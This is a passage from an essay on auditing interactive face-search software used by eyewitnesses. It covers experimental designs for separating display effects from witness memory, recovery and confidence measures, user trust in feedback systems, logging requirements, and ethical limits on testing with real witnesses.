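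All four versions need the same measure of success, and the simplest is whether the thief ranks first after ten rounds. The program should keep him in its ranking but off the screen, because some versions would otherwise give people more chances to recognise him. The auditor runs each version with both starts and calculates the loss. The table shows four invented patterns, in percentage points.

| Fixed display, fresh people | Adaptive display, fresh people | Fixed display, same person | Adaptive display, same person | Likely cause |
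|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | The display |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 | The person |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 40 | Both, each making the other worse |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | The update rule |

In the first pattern, the designer should show more varied faces. In the second, that would help little, and the operator should instead discount repeated choices or divide the work among several witnesses, if there are any. In the last pattern, the first choice does as much harm even when it can't affect later screens or the people who choose later, so the program is probably giving it too much weight.

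In the third pattern, the display and the person each add 10 points to the loss of 5. Together they would produce a loss of 25 if their effects simply added up, so the other 15 points come from the combination. This extra loss is hard to measure. With 100 sessions for each start in each version, or 800 in all, its 95% interval is about 26 points either way. Halving that margin would take 3,200 sessions. With 800 sessions, the overall effect of the display or the person can be measured to within about 13 points.

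Comparing one person with several also tests an assumption in PicHunter. Cox and colleagues acknowledged that a user's state of mind probably carries over from one round to the next, but expected the effect to be small.

However, ten people also have different ideas of what makes two faces similar, which could help a search recover from a mistake even if nobody's memory has changed. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can end each one-person session with a lineup of the thief and five new faces. If people choose him just as often after a misdirected start, their original memory is probably intact.

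### Measuring recovery

Zhang and colleagues' tests of ReCoVR provide two useful measures. The first is drift, the share of rounds in which the target's rank gets worse. It was 12.7% for ReCoVR and 18.5% for UMIVR, the older system. The second compares how often the rank improves right after a round in which it didn't improve with how often it improves overall. With UMIVR, the rank was less likely than usual to improve after such a round, but this was not the case with ReCoVR.

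These measures cover single rounds, but a search can improve several times without getting back to where it would have been. The auditor should therefore also measure how many misdirected searches catch up with the typical neutral search, and how many rounds they take. The results must include searches that never catch up. For example, if 20 of 100 searches recover in an average of two rounds with one program, and 90 of 100 recover in an average of five with another, the first program looks faster only if the auditor ignores its 80 failed searches.

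The auditor should test recovery from errors with people as well as simulators. In *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback*, machine-written feedback on a wrong clip raised the share of searches that ranked the right answer first by 8.6 percentage points, and feedback from people raised it by 5.8. The researchers had selected cases in which machine-written feedback was known to help, which probably exaggerated the difference. The people giving feedback could also watch the whole video, so the experiment did not test their memory.

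### Is a confident answer still a good sign?

The target should be absent from half of the test searches, because a program that always ranks someone first can produce a convincing wrong answer. At the end of the session, the participant should state how sure she is before anyone reacts. Asking after every round could strengthen her commitment to an early choice, so the auditor should do that only with a separate group.

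The next table gives invented results for people who were at least 90% sure of their choice. Each start had 100 searches with the thief in the collection and 100 without him.

| Start | Confident choices | Chose the thief | Chose someone else, thief present | Chose someone, thief absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44 | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| Misdirected | 45 | 15 | 12 | 18 |

About the same number of people are confident after a neutral start as after a misdirected one, but 82% of the confident people are right in the first case and only 33% in the second. An investigator who relied on confidence alone would not notice the difference. Both percentages depend on the thief being present in half of the searches. If he were present in only 10%, they would fall to 39% and 8%.

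The auditor should check the program's own probabilities in the same way. If the program gives each of 100 leading candidates a 95% probability of being right and only 60 are, it may be counting repeated choices as new evidence.

### How giving feedback affects trust

Users' impressions of a system can change when its accuracy doesn't, so they may not notice when a search has gone wrong. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from their corrections. Others only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance, with errors in 18 images.

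People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. The researchers suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable.

A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. In the first experiment, with 107 people, those who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. According to the abstract, correcting also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. The experiment reused some of the 2020 data, so it was not a fully independent replication.

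The changes in people's accuracy estimates over time are more useful to an auditor. In the face-box experiment, people in all groups thought accuracy had fallen by the last round. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants judged whether a program had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. They thought the program was becoming more accurate, whether or not they gave feedback.

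Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people lose trust when errors are obvious and become more accepting when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. Choosing the closest of six faces is partly a matter of opinion, so a witness might well feel that a search is improving when it isn't. But the tasks differed in other ways, and none of the systems actually learned from its users. The auditor can test whether participants make this mistake by asking them if the search is getting closer and comparing their answers with the thief's actual rank.

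### What the log must contain

An auditor needs a complete log to tell what caused an error. Friese, Kruff and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LISP*, which describes a search platform they used to record 122 sessions by 61 people. The platform logs the time of each action, the rank and score of each document, the decision to stop and any reason the user gives. A log for witness searches or face-recognition review needs more detail, as proposed below.

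| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Start | The probe or description, the collection, the software version, the settings and any random seed |
| Display | Every item and its position, including items the person ignored |
| Score shown | The exact figure or label, when it appeared and who could see it |
| Choice | The item or "none of these", the question asked and the time taken |
| Undo | The original choice, its replacement and the program's probabilities before both |
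| Rerun | The reason, who requested it, any edits to the probe and the full new results |
| Confidence statement | The person's exact words, the time and anything anyone had said about the choice |
| End | Who or what stopped the search, and why |

The log should also mark missing information as missing. Similarly, Zerhoudi's software records what it drops when it converts search logs to a common format. In one large collection, it dropped 14,311 sessions because they contained only one query.

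The auditor can test the log by asking someone who wasn't present to rerun the session from it. If the same choices don't produce the same screens, the log is incomplete. The auditor can then change the first choice and see how the second screen would have differed. This exposes the machine route in a real case without involving the witness again, but it can't show what she would have chosen from the new screen.

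### Limits of the test

Mock witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, so they may choose more casually than a real witness. They may also give up a wrong choice more easily because they have never defended it to a detective. Real witnesses may have been frightened or waited weeks before the search. The experiment can show that a program is vulnerable to a bad start, but the 30-point loss may not apply to police work.

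Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If a program locks in on an innocent person once in 1,000 sessions, a test with 200 sessions has only an 18% chance of including such a case. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 sessions without a failure. Simulations can help find rare machine errors, but estimating how often a user's memory and the system's display reinforce each other requires tests with people.

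Researchers must not deliberately mislead a real witness, because the experiment could damage the only memory of a crime and put an innocent person under suspicion. Mock witnesses should consent to a study that may include misleading material, and the researchers should explain the deception afterwards. With real witnesses, an agency can randomly assign one of two first screens only if it has good reason to think both are safe. Even then, it can compare how quickly the searches narrow, but it often can't compare their accuracy because nobody knows who committed the crime.
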